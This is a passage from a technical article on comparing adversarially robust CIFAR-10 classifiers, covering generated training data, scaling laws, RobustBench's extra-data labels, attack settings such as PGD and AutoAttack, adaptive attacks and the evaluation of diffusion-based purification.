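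Longer training raised the plateau. With 20 million EDM images and batches of 2,048, best robust accuracy was 63.69% after 20 million processed images, 65.66% after 40 million and 67.31% after 120 million. Without generated images, doubling training from 20 to 40 million processed images lowered best robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%. The generated images therefore added 9.1 points at 20 million processed images and 12.5 at 40 million. Data and training length interact in much the same way as data and method did in the records of 2020.

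### Does the quality of the images matter?

Image quality is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that a separate network extracts from generated and real images. A lower FID is better. A diffusion model makes worse images when it takes fewer steps, so Wang and colleagues could vary the quality while using the same generator. With a million images from 5 steps (FID 35.5), robust accuracy was 57.78%, which was 3.4 points higher than with no generated images. It rose to 62.81% with 10 steps (FID 2.5) and 63.35% with 20 steps (FID 1.8).

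FID predicts robust accuracy less reliably across different kinds of generator. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, a million images from StyleGAN2, with an FID of 2.57, gave 58.17%, while a million from DDPM, with a slightly worse FID of 3.15, gave 60.73%. BigGAN images, with an FID of 13.8, gave only 55.99%, less than Wang and colleagues got from their 5-step images. The paper attributes these differences to how varied the images are. For 70% of the BigGAN images, the most similar picture was another BigGAN image rather than a real one, compared with 42% for DDPM. Networks trained only on BigGAN images scored more than 50 points higher on new BigGAN images than on the CIFAR-10 test set.

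### Scaling laws

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, turned such observations into formulas. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, with almost no repeats, and fitted scaling laws, which predict a network's loss from its size and its data. One of them has the form

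$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E,$$

where $L$ is the TRADES loss on the test set, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows, while $E$ is a floor that neither can lower. $B$ and $E$ depend on image quality:

$$B = 9.89\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28}, \qquad E = 0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}.$$

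A straight line then converts loss into robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is about one point higher than under AutoAttack:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L.$$

For a WRN-70-16 with 267 million weights, 100 million images and the best generator in the study (FID 1.65), the three terms are 0.064, 0.109 and 0.561, which gives about 71%. Doubling the number of images would add 1.2 points, and doubling the network size 0.7. The returns from more images diminish steadily. Going from 10 to 100 million would add 5.7 points, and going from 100 million to a billion would add 3.4.

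With an unlimited network and unlimited images of this quality, only the floor remains, and robust accuracy levels off at about 84%. With perfect images (FID 0), the floor is 0.48 and the ceiling rises to the 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues report. The 90% estimate is fairly uncertain because it extrapolates far beyond any network they trained, and because a second formula they fitted has a floor of 0.52, which the same conversion turns into a ceiling of about 87%.

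They also compared the accuracy ceiling with human performance. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and three members of the team tried to label those altered images. Assuming people would label all the other images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%. Using these answers and GPT-4's, the researchers judged that 727 of the altered images no longer clearly showed the object named by their label. Three team members are a small sample, and the attack targeted the network rather than people. Still, the result suggests that some of the remaining errors are faults of the test, which more training data would not fix.

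The formulas also show how to divide a fixed amount of compute between $N$ and $D$. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, and it is best to increase both at about the same rate. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a WRN-82-8 with 79 million weights on about 3.4 times as many images, and reached 71.59% under AutoAttack instead of 70.69%. Someone who compared only the architectures, and not the amounts of data, might conclude that deep, narrow networks are more robust.

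Their best network, a WRN-94-16 with 366 million weights, reached 73.71%. They trained it on 300 million distinct generated images, using some twice for a total of 500 million, and mixed in one CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. By their formula, training took about seven times as much computation as Wang and colleagues' network, and the result was three points higher. Matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the most powerful graphics processors of the time.

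### The leaderboard in 2026

The WRN-94-16 still ranked first on RobustBench for this threat model in April 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), from June, also lists it first, and the 98 CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from the same leaderboard all date from 2018 to 2024. Another network scores higher under AutoAttack (75.28%) but ranks second because a stronger attack lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. Research on training methods has continued. For example, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal representations as an additional training signal and finds that they improve adversarial training beyond what the generated images contribute.

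The leaderboard gives another estimate of how much of the progress comes from more data. The top 37 entries all used external or generated images, or built on a network that did. (Whether generated images count as extra data is disputed.) The best entry without such images ranks 38th, at 58.09%. Mądry and colleagues' network, from the original adversarial-training paper, is at 44.04%. The top entry is 29.7 points above that network, and 14.1 of those points were achievable without added images. The other 15.6 came with added images, but also with larger networks and far longer training, which the added images made worthwhile.

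Among the top models, the gains are much smaller when models use the same number of generated images. With 20 million generated images, a WRN-28-10 trained with a new loss reaches 67.73%, compared with 67.31% for Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10. With 50 million, a modified WRN-70-16 reaches 71.07%, compared with 70.69% for the standard one. Both differences are about 0.4 points, less than Gowal and colleagues gained by picking their 500,000 external images with a different classifier.

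## Do generated images count as extra data?

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table has an "Extra data" column with a tick or a cross for each model. The network of Carmon and colleagues has a tick because they trained it with 500,000 external images. The network at the top of the table has a cross, although Bartoldson and colleagues trained it on 300 million generated images. The table mentions these images only in a note under the paper's title.

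Croce and colleagues include the column because extra data "gives a clear advantage for both clean and robust accuracy". Their paper made an exception for generated images. Of the three leading models at the time, the two trained with external images had a tick, while the one trained with a million generated images had a cross and a note. Their submission instructions don't define extra data, and whoever submits a model fills in a true-or-false field called "additional_data" by hand.

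If the extra-data column is meant to mark an advantage, it should include generated images. Among the top 37 models, the 19 marked with a cross all used at least a million generated images. The best network trained with external images and no generated ones reaches 66.56%, seven points below the leader. A reader who skips the models with a tick to compare methods on equal data still has to go past all 19 before reaching a model trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

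The ticks are also inconsistent. MeanSparse, which modifies an already trained network, has two entries in the CIFAR-10 table and one near the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table. All three have a tick, but the original networks have a cross.

### How the 500,000 external images were chosen

80 Million Tiny Images contains 79.3 million pictures collected by entering keywords into image search engines. Most of the pictures belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and the keywords don't reliably describe what a picture shows. Carmon and colleagues therefore trained a classifier with eleven classes, the ten from CIFAR-10 and one for everything else. For the eleventh class, they used a million random pictures whose keywords don't occur in CIFAR-10.

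CIFAR-10 comes from the same collection, so the candidates included the test images and near-copies of them. The researchers removed every picture within a Euclidean distance of 2000/255 of any test image, which is equivalent to a difference of about 36 brightness levels in each of the 3,072 colour values. This removed 13.5 million pictures, or about 1,350 for each test image, and most of these can't have been copies. From the remaining 65.8 million, the researchers took, for each class, the 50,000 pictures that the classifier assigned to it most confidently. Many of the pictures classified as frogs or deer showed neither animal, but the researchers kept them, partly because unlabelled data in practice would also contain irrelevant images.

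The test set influenced the selection in one small way. The researchers used an earlier version of the classifier because its accuracy started to fall late in training, and they measured that accuracy partly on CIFAR-10 test images. Choosing between a few versions of one classifier is unlikely to have changed the final results much.

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew the collection, which contained offensive pictures and derogatory category names. Carmon and colleagues had separately released the 500,000 images they selected from it, but researchers can no longer get the full collection from its creators to repeat or enlarge the selection. This gave researchers a practical reason to look for a substitute.

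### The case for a separate category

In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, a team at DeepMind asked how much more robustness the original training set could yield without outside images. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a generative model and an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the original training set.
2. Draw new images from the generative model and use the classifier to give them pseudo-labels.
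3. Adversarially train the final network on the original and generated images together.

The last step minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{original}}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,c(x)\big)\right],$$

where $c(x)$ is the pseudo-label and $\alpha$ is the share of original images. On CIFAR-10, no step uses a photograph from outside the 50,000. The generated images depend only on those photographs, random numbers and the design of the two models, so anyone with the benchmark and enough computing power could make them.

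If the learner in the Gaussian model described earlier generates a million new examples around its estimate of $\mu$ and averages them, it gets the old estimate back, errors included. A million external examples would have reduced the errors. So generated examples can't make up for the shortage of data in that model, and their benefit on photographs must have another explanation. Adversarial training probably extracts less information from 50,000 photographs than they contain, and the generator's design probably adds useful assumptions about what pictures look like.

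Even a very crude generator helps a little. For each class, the DeepMind team fitted a multivariate Gaussian distribution, which records the average image and how the colour values vary together, to the 5,000 training images and drew 100,000 new images from it. The new images were extremely blurry, but mixing them with the originals raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 54.44% to 55.37%. Some of the gain may be luck, because it comes from the best of several mixtures, with 80% original images, and ten baseline runs had a spread of 0.39 points. Still, every mixture with 50% to 90% original images beat the baseline.

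The team also worked out conditions under which a network trained on generated images can match one trained on the true distribution. The pseudo-labels must be correct for every realistic image, and the generated images must have the same distribution as real ones. If the network has unlimited capacity, the generator no longer has to match the real distribution, but it must give every kind of realistic image some chance of appearing and must not produce altered images that fool the labelling classifier. This helps explain why blurry images can be useful.

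These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and real generators and labellers do not fully meet them. Most of the experiments used a labelling classifier that was right on 95.68% of test images. With one that was right on only 74.47%, a WRN-28-10 trained with a million DDPM images still reached 58.15% robust accuracy.

A large network may well gain more than a small one from the same imperfect generated images, which would complicate comparisons between architectures. In one experiment, networks were trained on 99% blurry samples and 1% BigGAN images, with the BigGAN images standing in for real data. When the 1% covered all ten classes, a WRN-70-16 was 17.37 points more robust on new BigGAN images than a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the gap was 6.5 points. The two tasks differ, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable.

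One of the team's tests doesn't fit the argument for a separate category. For Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet with smaller pictures, the team used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet and kept only samples from the 200 classes. These samples raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 26.66%. But they brought in external data, because the diffusion model had learned from many photographs outside the Tiny ImageNet training set, and possibly from some of the test images. A leaderboard note giving only the number of synthetic images would not show this.

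### Computation and tuning

Computation can make a comparison unequal, just as outside photographs can. Using generated images requires training the generator, producing the images and then training the model on them. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so a laboratory that can run it on hundreds of millions of images has an advantage, even if all of them derive from the same 50,000 photographs.

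The choice of generator matters too, as the results for BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and DDPM showed. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* used downloaded, ready-made models for three of its four neural generators, so its results also benefited from other people's tuning.

The choice of generated images can have a similar effect. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) used a network trained to tell synthetic images from real ones to score 6 million DDPM images by how close they were to the original distribution. It split them by score into ten equal groups and trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 plus each group. Robust accuracy differed by up to 4 points between the closest group and the most distant one. Two papers could therefore each add 600,000 images from the same generator and still not have equivalent data.

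Generated images don't always help much. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the improvements from earlier attempts to use them on ImageNet as limited.

Computation and tuning are reasons to report generated images, but they don't show that the images contain information about the test set.

### Are generated images too similar to the test images?

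In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that generated images inflate robustness scores. They compared images by their features and found that large generated datasets are significantly more similar to the test set than the original training set is. The test images that benefited most also had the highest similarity scores. Training on a small fraction of the generated images, such as the most similar 1%, could give robustness comparable to training on all of them. They conclude that models effectively train on near-duplicates of test images, which they call an "Implicit Information Advantage".

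The size of the generated datasets alone could explain the greater similarity. Suppose that each generated image has a one-in-a-million chance of closely resembling a particular test image. A set of 50,000 images would then have about a 5% chance of containing at least one close match, while a set of 50 million would almost certainly contain one. The same would be true of 50 million new photographs. Pan and colleagues also attribute the similarity to the random generation of very large datasets.

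Separating the effect of set size from leakage requires comparing equal numbers of images. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, the DeepMind team took 10,000 generated images, 10,000 training images and the 10,000 test images, and found each generated image's closest neighbour among all the others. For DDPM, the neighbour was a training image in 29.29% of cases, a test image in 29.17%, and another DDPM image in the rest. If the generator had mostly copied its training images, the training share would be much higher than the test share. For mixup, which blends pairs of training images, the shares were 90.34% and 3.91%, so the method can detect images that stay close to the training set.

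With samples of this size, chance can produce a difference of about 1.5 points, so the DDPM figures are effectively equal. However, the result depends on the similarity measure. With features from a different network, the neighbour was a training image in 31.20% of cases and a test image in 26.39%. That difference is too large to be chance, but it suggests that the generated images are closer to the training images, not the test images.

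The team also measured the share of test images that were the closest test image to at least one image in a sample. The share was 49.10% for 10,000 DDPM images and 52.27% for 10,000 real training images, so the generated images covered the test set slightly less well than the same number of real photographs. This suggests that DDPM models the distribution well and has no special access to the test set. Newer generators might copy more of their training images, but a copied training image reveals a test image only if the two are near-duplicates. In that case, a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone was also trained on the near-duplicate.

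The result for the most similar 1% is weaker evidence than it looks, because selecting those training images requires comparing the generated images with the test images. This gives the smaller dataset an advantage that the full dataset doesn't have.

A random 1% might also do nearly as well. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with a fixed amount of training, 500,000 generated images, which were not selected for similarity to the test set, came within 1.8 points of the robust accuracy achieved with 50 million. So if a selected 1% comes close to the full dataset, similarity may not be the reason.

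Two experiments would test the argument more directly:

- Remove the generated images most similar to the test set, retrain, and compare the result with removing the same number at random. If similarity to the test images produces the gain, the first removal should do far more damage. Carmon and colleagues' distance filter could serve as a starting point, but it compares pixels and would miss a copy shifted slightly to one side.
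- Select the 1% most similar to one half of the test set and measure robust accuracy on both halves. An advantage on the first half only would indicate leakage. An equal gain on both would mean that the selected images are useful in general.

Pan and colleagues may still be right that the scores overestimate how well robustness generalises. The test images come from the same collection as the training images, so a generator that imitates CIFAR-10 closely could raise scores on CIFAR-10 by more than it helps with photographs from elsewhere. This could happen even if the generated images leaked no test data. A newly collected test set could measure the difference.

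### What "amount of data" can mean

When authors say that two networks had the same amount of data, they may be counting the distinct images in the training set, the labels that people assigned, the images processed during training (including repeats), or the images used by any component, including the generator and the classifiers that select or label images. The table gives these counts for three versions of a WRN-28-10.

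| | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 external images | With 1 million DDPM images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct training images | 50,000 | 550,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Labels assigned by people | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Images processed | 10–20 million | 20 million | 20 million |
| Real images used to train any component | 50,000 | about 1.55 million | 50,000 |

The 1.55 million images include the million random ones that Carmon and colleagues used to train their selection classifier, which scored the 65.8 million candidates.

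The right count depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who has 50,000 photographs and can't obtain more needs to know how many real images each method requires, so DDPM images are not extra data for that person, provided that the generator learned only from the 50,000. They do count as extra data in a test of whether a new loss function works better than an old one, because adding them can raise robust accuracy by six points without any change in the loss. The number of human labels usually matters less, as the SVHN results showed.

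The counts differ most when a network trains only on generated images. The DeepMind team trained a WRN-28-10 on a million DDPM images and no original ones. It reached 58.43% robust accuracy, four percentage points more than the same architecture trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. But the generator and the classifier that labelled its images had been trained on all 50,000 originals.

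## How can attack settings distort a comparison?

Two networks trained on the same images can still get different scores if one faces a stronger attack. Carmon and colleagues tested their own network and several earlier ones with four attacks at 8/255. Three were versions of PGD: one with Mądry and colleagues' settings, one with the TRADES settings, and one they tuned to damage their own network as much as possible. The fourth was the Carlini-Wagner attack, whose loss compares the raw score of the right class with that of the highest-scoring wrong class.

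| Network | PGD, Mądry settings | PGD, TRADES settings | PGD, tuned | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 63.1% | 63.1% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| TRADES | 55.8% | 56.6% | 55.4% | 65.0% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 57.4% | 58.2% | 57.7% | – |
| Mądry and colleagues | 45.8% | – | – | 47.8% |

Under the tuned PGD attack, the network trained with 500,000 external images scores 62.5%, which is 7.1 points higher than TRADES. But if one paper gave only that score and another gave only the Carlini-Wagner score for TRADES (65.0%), a reader comparing the two would conclude that TRADES is 2.5 points more robust and that the external images did harm.

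Carmon and colleagues avoided this by judging each network by its lowest score under any attack. Comparing the networks under the same attack would not have been enough, because the seven-point lead does not appear under every attack. Under Carlini-Wagner, the networks differ by only 0.1 points, or one of the 1,000 images used for that attack. The networks later scored 59.53% and 53.08% under AutoAttack, so most of the lead was real.

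### Settings that differ between papers

An attack gives only an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, so a weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is. Authors who attack their own network weakly and copy their rivals' scores from a leaderboard gain an advantage, even if unintentionally. Carmon and colleagues instead tuned their attack to be strong against their own network. On the pretrained network, this attack was slightly weaker than PGD with the Mądry settings.

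The limit on perturbation size has the most obvious effect, since a smaller limit gives a higher score. Seven entries in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, including TRADES, use a limit of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. TRADES and at least two of the others were tested as well as trained with this limit. TRADES loses 31.8 points between no attack and 0.031, or about 4 points per brightness level (1/255), so the difference of a tenth of a level is worth roughly 0.4 points. That is small compared with the effect of external images, but as large as the recent gains among top models trained with equal numbers of generated images.

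A larger change in the limit can reorder the networks completely. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked the same small CIFAR-10 networks at three limits. Converted from error rates to robust accuracy, four of their results are:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
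| Training with a robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a perturbation limit of 1/255 and last at 8/255. Rankings can change in this way because robust accuracy at a given limit counts only the images that lie farther than that limit from the decision boundary. One network may have most images just beyond a small limit, while another has fewer images beyond it but has those much farther from the boundary. The networks were trained against different threat models, which probably contributed to the change in ranking. Risse and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the perturbation limit. Of the 22 papers they surveyed from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for a single limit.

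The number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts (new random starting points) determine how thoroughly PGD searches. Too few steps or restarts raise the measured robust accuracy, as does a step size that is too small to make progress or too large to converge. These settings mattered little for Carmon and colleagues' network. With 20 to 60 steps and three step sizes, robust accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 63.4%, and 20 restarts with the strongest setting lowered it to 62.3%. AutoAttack lowered it by another 2.8 points, far more than the restarts had, and its targeted Auto-PGD attack could achieve nearly all of that drop alone.

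Restarts had a larger effect in another case. A PGD attack with 1,000 restarts lowered the pretrained network's score from 57.4% to 52.9%, but it used only a tenth of the test images, so part of the drop may come from the choice of images.

The attack's loss can matter far more than its number of steps. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

$$(p_y-1)\,\nabla z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla z_i,$$

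where $z_i$ is the raw score of class $i$, $p_i$ is the probability computed from the scores, and $y$ is the right class. If the network is almost certain of the right class, $p_y$ is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and the gradient almost disappears. Take a network with two classes and raw scores of 2 and 0. It gives the wrong class a probability of 12%, and PGD has a usable gradient. Multiply both scores by 100, and the probability of the wrong class falls to about $10^{-87}$, which a 32-bit number stores as exactly zero. The labels are the same for every image, and the network is exactly as robust as before, but PGD can't move.

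Croce and Hein found a published network whose measured robustness depended heavily on the attack. The network, trained by a method called "controlling neural level sets", had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%, while AutoAttack lowered it to 40.22%. Just dividing the network's raw scores by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective.

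Unlike a weak attack, a small test set can make a score too low as well as too high. If a network has a robust accuracy of $p$ on the whole test set, its score on $n$ randomly chosen images typically differs from $p$ by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For $p=0.6$, that is 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 images and 2.2 with 512. Some of the error cancels when both networks are tested on the same images, because an unusually easy sample raises both scores. This cancellation doesn't happen when one network is scored on a subset and the other on all 10,000 images.

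### What happened when others re-tested published claims

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. It found lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one network, and the drop was more than 10 points for 13 of them. The original evaluation of the one exception used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, and AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the published figure.

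The corrections were uneven enough to change the ranking. The first four networks below are all WRN-28-10s. Carmon and colleagues used external images, and the others trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

| Network | Published score | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 71.40% | 36.45% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.53% |
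| Feature-scattering training | 60.6% | 64.42% | 36.64% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 59.09% | 29.35% |
| Mądry and colleagues (WRN-34-10) | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% |

Under AutoAttack, adversarial interpolation is 23.1 points behind the network trained with 500,000 extra images, although the published scores put it 6.2 points ahead. All three of the newer methods that used no extra images also fall below the original 2017 recipe under AutoAttack. Someone could have cited the published scores as proof that a good training method is worth more than extra data.

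### Why identical settings are not enough

The middle column of that table puts adversarial interpolation 9.7 points ahead of Carmon and colleagues' network, even though every result in the column comes from the same attack with the same settings, which is usually considered a fair test.

To see what went wrong, write each measured score $\hat R$ as the true robust accuracy $R$ plus a gap $g$, which is never negative and is the share of images that the network gets right under attack only because the search failed. For two networks A and B,

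$$\hat R_A-\hat R_B=(R_A-R_B)+(g_A-g_B).$$

A bound is tight if $g$ is small. The comparison is fair if $g_A$ and $g_B$ are equal, but identical settings don't guarantee this. Taking AutoAttack's results as the true values, the cross-entropy attack has a gap of 35.0 points for adversarial interpolation and 2.2 for Carmon and colleagues' network. Because of this 32.7-point difference, adversarial interpolation leads by 9.7 points under the cross-entropy attack but trails by 23.1 under AutoAttack. The Carlini-Wagner column at the start of this section also has unequal gaps, though they differ less, with about 12 points for TRADES and 5 for Carmon and colleagues' network.

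AutoAttack reduces the problem by combining four attacks that fail on different networks, so when one fails, the others usually make up for it. The largest shortfall on any network, compared with the best of the other attacks, was 89 points for cross-entropy Auto-PGD, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and under 12 for targeted Auto-PGD.

Still, nobody can normally calculate $g$, because that would require knowing $R$. A proof helps in a few cases. One small network on RobustBench scores 32.64% under AutoAttack and has a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, so the gap is at most 0.4 points. For the large networks that lead the table there is only indirect evidence. If several very different attacks arrive at nearly the same number, the bound is probably tight. Croce and colleagues mention that the two best attacks on Mądry and colleagues' network, in a separate contest open to any attack,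 differed by only 0.03 points. (They also warn that researchers have tested new attacks on this network so often that some attacks may be overfitted to it.)

### When a further attack lowers the AutoAttack score

An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs or adjusts for a particular defence after studying how it works. RobustBench shows AutoAttack's score and, in a separate column, the lowest score that any evaluation has produced. For most entries the two are equal or differ by a few hundredths of a point. The large differences come from networks with unusual components, and three of these were additions to networks already on the leaderboard:

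| Addition | Original network | AutoAttack | After a further attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block on a WRN-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on a WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on a modified WRN-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Each addition seems to make the network more robust under AutoAttack alone, by 4.7, 1.6 and 1.0 points, but after the further attack, each version scores below the network it was built on.

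A neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation. In one test, Auto-PGD generated adversarial examples using the original network, which has no such block. These examples fooled the version with the block on many images where AutoAttack had failed, so the block had mainly made harmful changes harder to find.

MeanSparse removes small variations of a network's internal features around their averages. Where it removes a variation, the gradient through it is zero, so it gives a gradient-following attacker no guidance. The further attack used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA): it replaced MeanSparse with a smooth approximation when computing gradients but kept the real operator when checking the label.

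Nobody ran these further attacks on the original networks, but this should not make the last column unfair, because they would add little there. Without MeanSparse there is nothing to approximate, so the BPDA attack becomes ordinary Auto-PGD, which is already part of AutoAttack. Examples made on the original network and tried on that same network would also add little.

In a fourth case, the correction was even larger relative to the score. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its gradients don't reliably predict the effect of a small change to the input. The original paper reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. FAB did not fool the network on any image, while the two Auto-PGD attacks lowered its accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%. Square Attack, which ignores gradients, lowered it to 20.44%. All four attacks together gave 18.50%,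 and allowing Square Attack 30 restarts instead of one lowered this to 7.40%.

### Are adaptive attacks too hard to standardise?

These cases suggest that every comparison should include an adaptive attack alongside the common one. The main objection is that adaptive attacks depend on who designs them. Two teams will design different attacks and get different scores, so a ranking based on them partly reflects how much effort went into attacking each network. Attempting an adaptive evaluation also doesn't guarantee a strong attack. Croce and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and colleagues, who broke several defences whose developers had already attempted adaptive evaluations. An earlier site, RobustML, relied on outsiders to submit attacks, but too few did.

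RobustBench's answer is to standardise what it can and leave the rest open. It accepts only networks that

- have gradients that are not zero in general,
- give the same output each time for the same image, and
- don't run an optimisation procedure while classifying.

These rules exclude most of the designs known to defeat standard attacks without making the network more robust. Croce and colleagues admit that this may bias the leaderboard against some kinds of defence, and they plan to relax the rules if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded networks. They test the remaining networks with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein had proposed as "the minimal test for any new defense", and outsiders can submit stronger attacks.

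AutoAttack also issues a warning when Square Attack lowers the score more than 0.2 points below what the gradient-based attacks reached. An attack that ignores gradients should not normally beat attacks that use them, so this suggests that the gradients are misleading. The warning is useful but misses some cases. RobustBench marks the k-winners-take-all network and the neural ODE network as potentially unreliable, but it marks neither of the MeanSparse entries, whose scores later fell by 2.2 and 3.1 points.

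Automation may make tailored testing easier. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that automatically combines AutoAttack's component attacks into ensembles. But a program that only recombines existing attacks would not have produced the smooth approximation that testing MeanSparse required.

A network keeps its AutoAttack score until somebody attacks it further, so the column of lowest known scores favours networks that have attracted little attention. This probably matters little for ordinary adversarially trained networks, but it matters more when researchers claim that a new component adds one or two points. Those researchers should be responsible for attacking the component as hard as they can.

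### Diffusion-based purification

The problem is most serious for defences that are too slow or too random for the usual tests. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which leaves the classifier alone and tries to clean the image first. It mixes random noise into the possibly altered image $x_a$,

$$x=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\eta,$$

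where $\eta$ is the noise and $\alpha$ sets how much of the image remains. A diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. With enough noise, the attacker's changes disappear along with it. With too much, so does the object in the picture.

DiffPure's measured robustness depended heavily on the choice of attack. With a WRN-28-10 as the classifier, it scored 89.58% against adversarial examples made for the classifier alone, 85.42% against Square Attack, 81.40% against a BPDA attack and 70.64% against AutoAttack with the full gradients. Computing the full gradients requires tracing them back through every denoising step, which normally takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues made a serious attempt at an adaptive evaluation. They kept memory use constant by solving a second equation to recompute the intermediate results, averaged the gradient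 over 20 random runs, and reported the lower score from two versions of AutoAttack.

The DiffPure paper tested on 512 random images instead of 10,000 because each attack step took 50 to 150 evaluations of the network. It also re-ran the competing networks on the same 512 images. Ten of the eleven CIFAR-10 networks compared at 8/255 scored higher on the subset than on the full test set, by up to 3.0 points. The best competing WRN-28-10, trained with 100 million generated images, scored 63.44% on the full set and 65.24% on the subset. DiffPure's lead over it was therefore 5.4 points, but would have appeared to be 7.2 if the paper had used the leaderboard figure.

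In Nie and colleagues' figures, four pairs of models changed places on the 512-image subset, two at 8/255 and two in the $\ell_2$ model, although the paper concluded that the methods' relative performance stayed the same. At 8/255, a WRN-28-10 trained with a million generated images led one trained with external images by 0.7 points on the full test set but trailed it by 0.4 on the subset. Another WRN-28-10, trained with 100 million generated images, went from 0.8 points behind a WRN-70-16 trained with a million to 0.8 points ahead of it. All four pairs were less than a point apart on the full test set. A lead of five points is unlikely to come from the choice of images alone, but 512 images can't settle differences of one or two. The spread of 0.39 points reported for DiffPure doesn't include this uncertainty, because the subset was fixed.

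DiffPure and its competitors were tested on the same images, with the same perturbation limit and the same family of attacks, but this did not guarantee that the upper bounds on their robust accuracy were equally tight. The competitors were deterministic and adversarially trained, and further attacks had barely lowered the accuracy AutoAttack measured for them, which suggested that their bounds were tight, but there was no such evidence for DiffPure.

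*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), which combines a review of robustness testing with a software framework, summarises later work by Kassis and colleagues (2025). They found that the robustness of diffusion-based purification collapses when the attack computes gradients correctly and samples the defence's randomness properly. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies of an image did not prevent the collapse. Talluri reports that a second group independently reached the same conclusion. The 70.64% is therefore best read as a loose upper bound, and the five-point lead is no longer evidence that purification beats adversarial training.

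### Evaluation protocols in 2025 and 2026

Recent proposals add checks before and after the common attack. For randomised defences, Talluri recommends at least 50 random draws per evaluation. His framework also tests whether an attack has converged, meaning that the gradient no longer points to a more harmful change within the permitted limit. An attack that stops well before this point is a poor measure of robustness. The framework runs this test before the attacks that need more compute, and Talluri reports that 92% of the cases it flagged for misleading gradients were flagged correctly.

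Such a check is also worth running on familiar methods. Li and colleagues (2025), whose work Talluri reviews, found that TRADES can produce misleading gradients with certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and the weight $\beta$. TRADES is one of the most common baselines, and authors often retrain it with their own settings. The same attack may therefore give a tighter bound for one TRADES network than for another trained with different settings.

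Another proposal replaces attacks, at least for screening, with a measure of how well a network's internal features separate the classes. It is about 30 times as fast as PGD. In Talluri's tests, its ranking of networks had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack's. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.81 means that the two methods order about 90% of all pairs the same way. This is good enough to discard hopeless candidates, but the pairs they order differently are likely to be close in robustness, and researchers usually want an answer for those pairs.

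## What does a controlled comparison look like?

If two networks were trained on different data, even equally effective attacks can't show which training method is better. That requires training more networks, and which ones depends on whether the claim is that a method is better on the same data or that it makes better use of more data. Either claim can be true without the other, because the first is about a single amount of data and the second is about how the method's lead changes as the amount grows.

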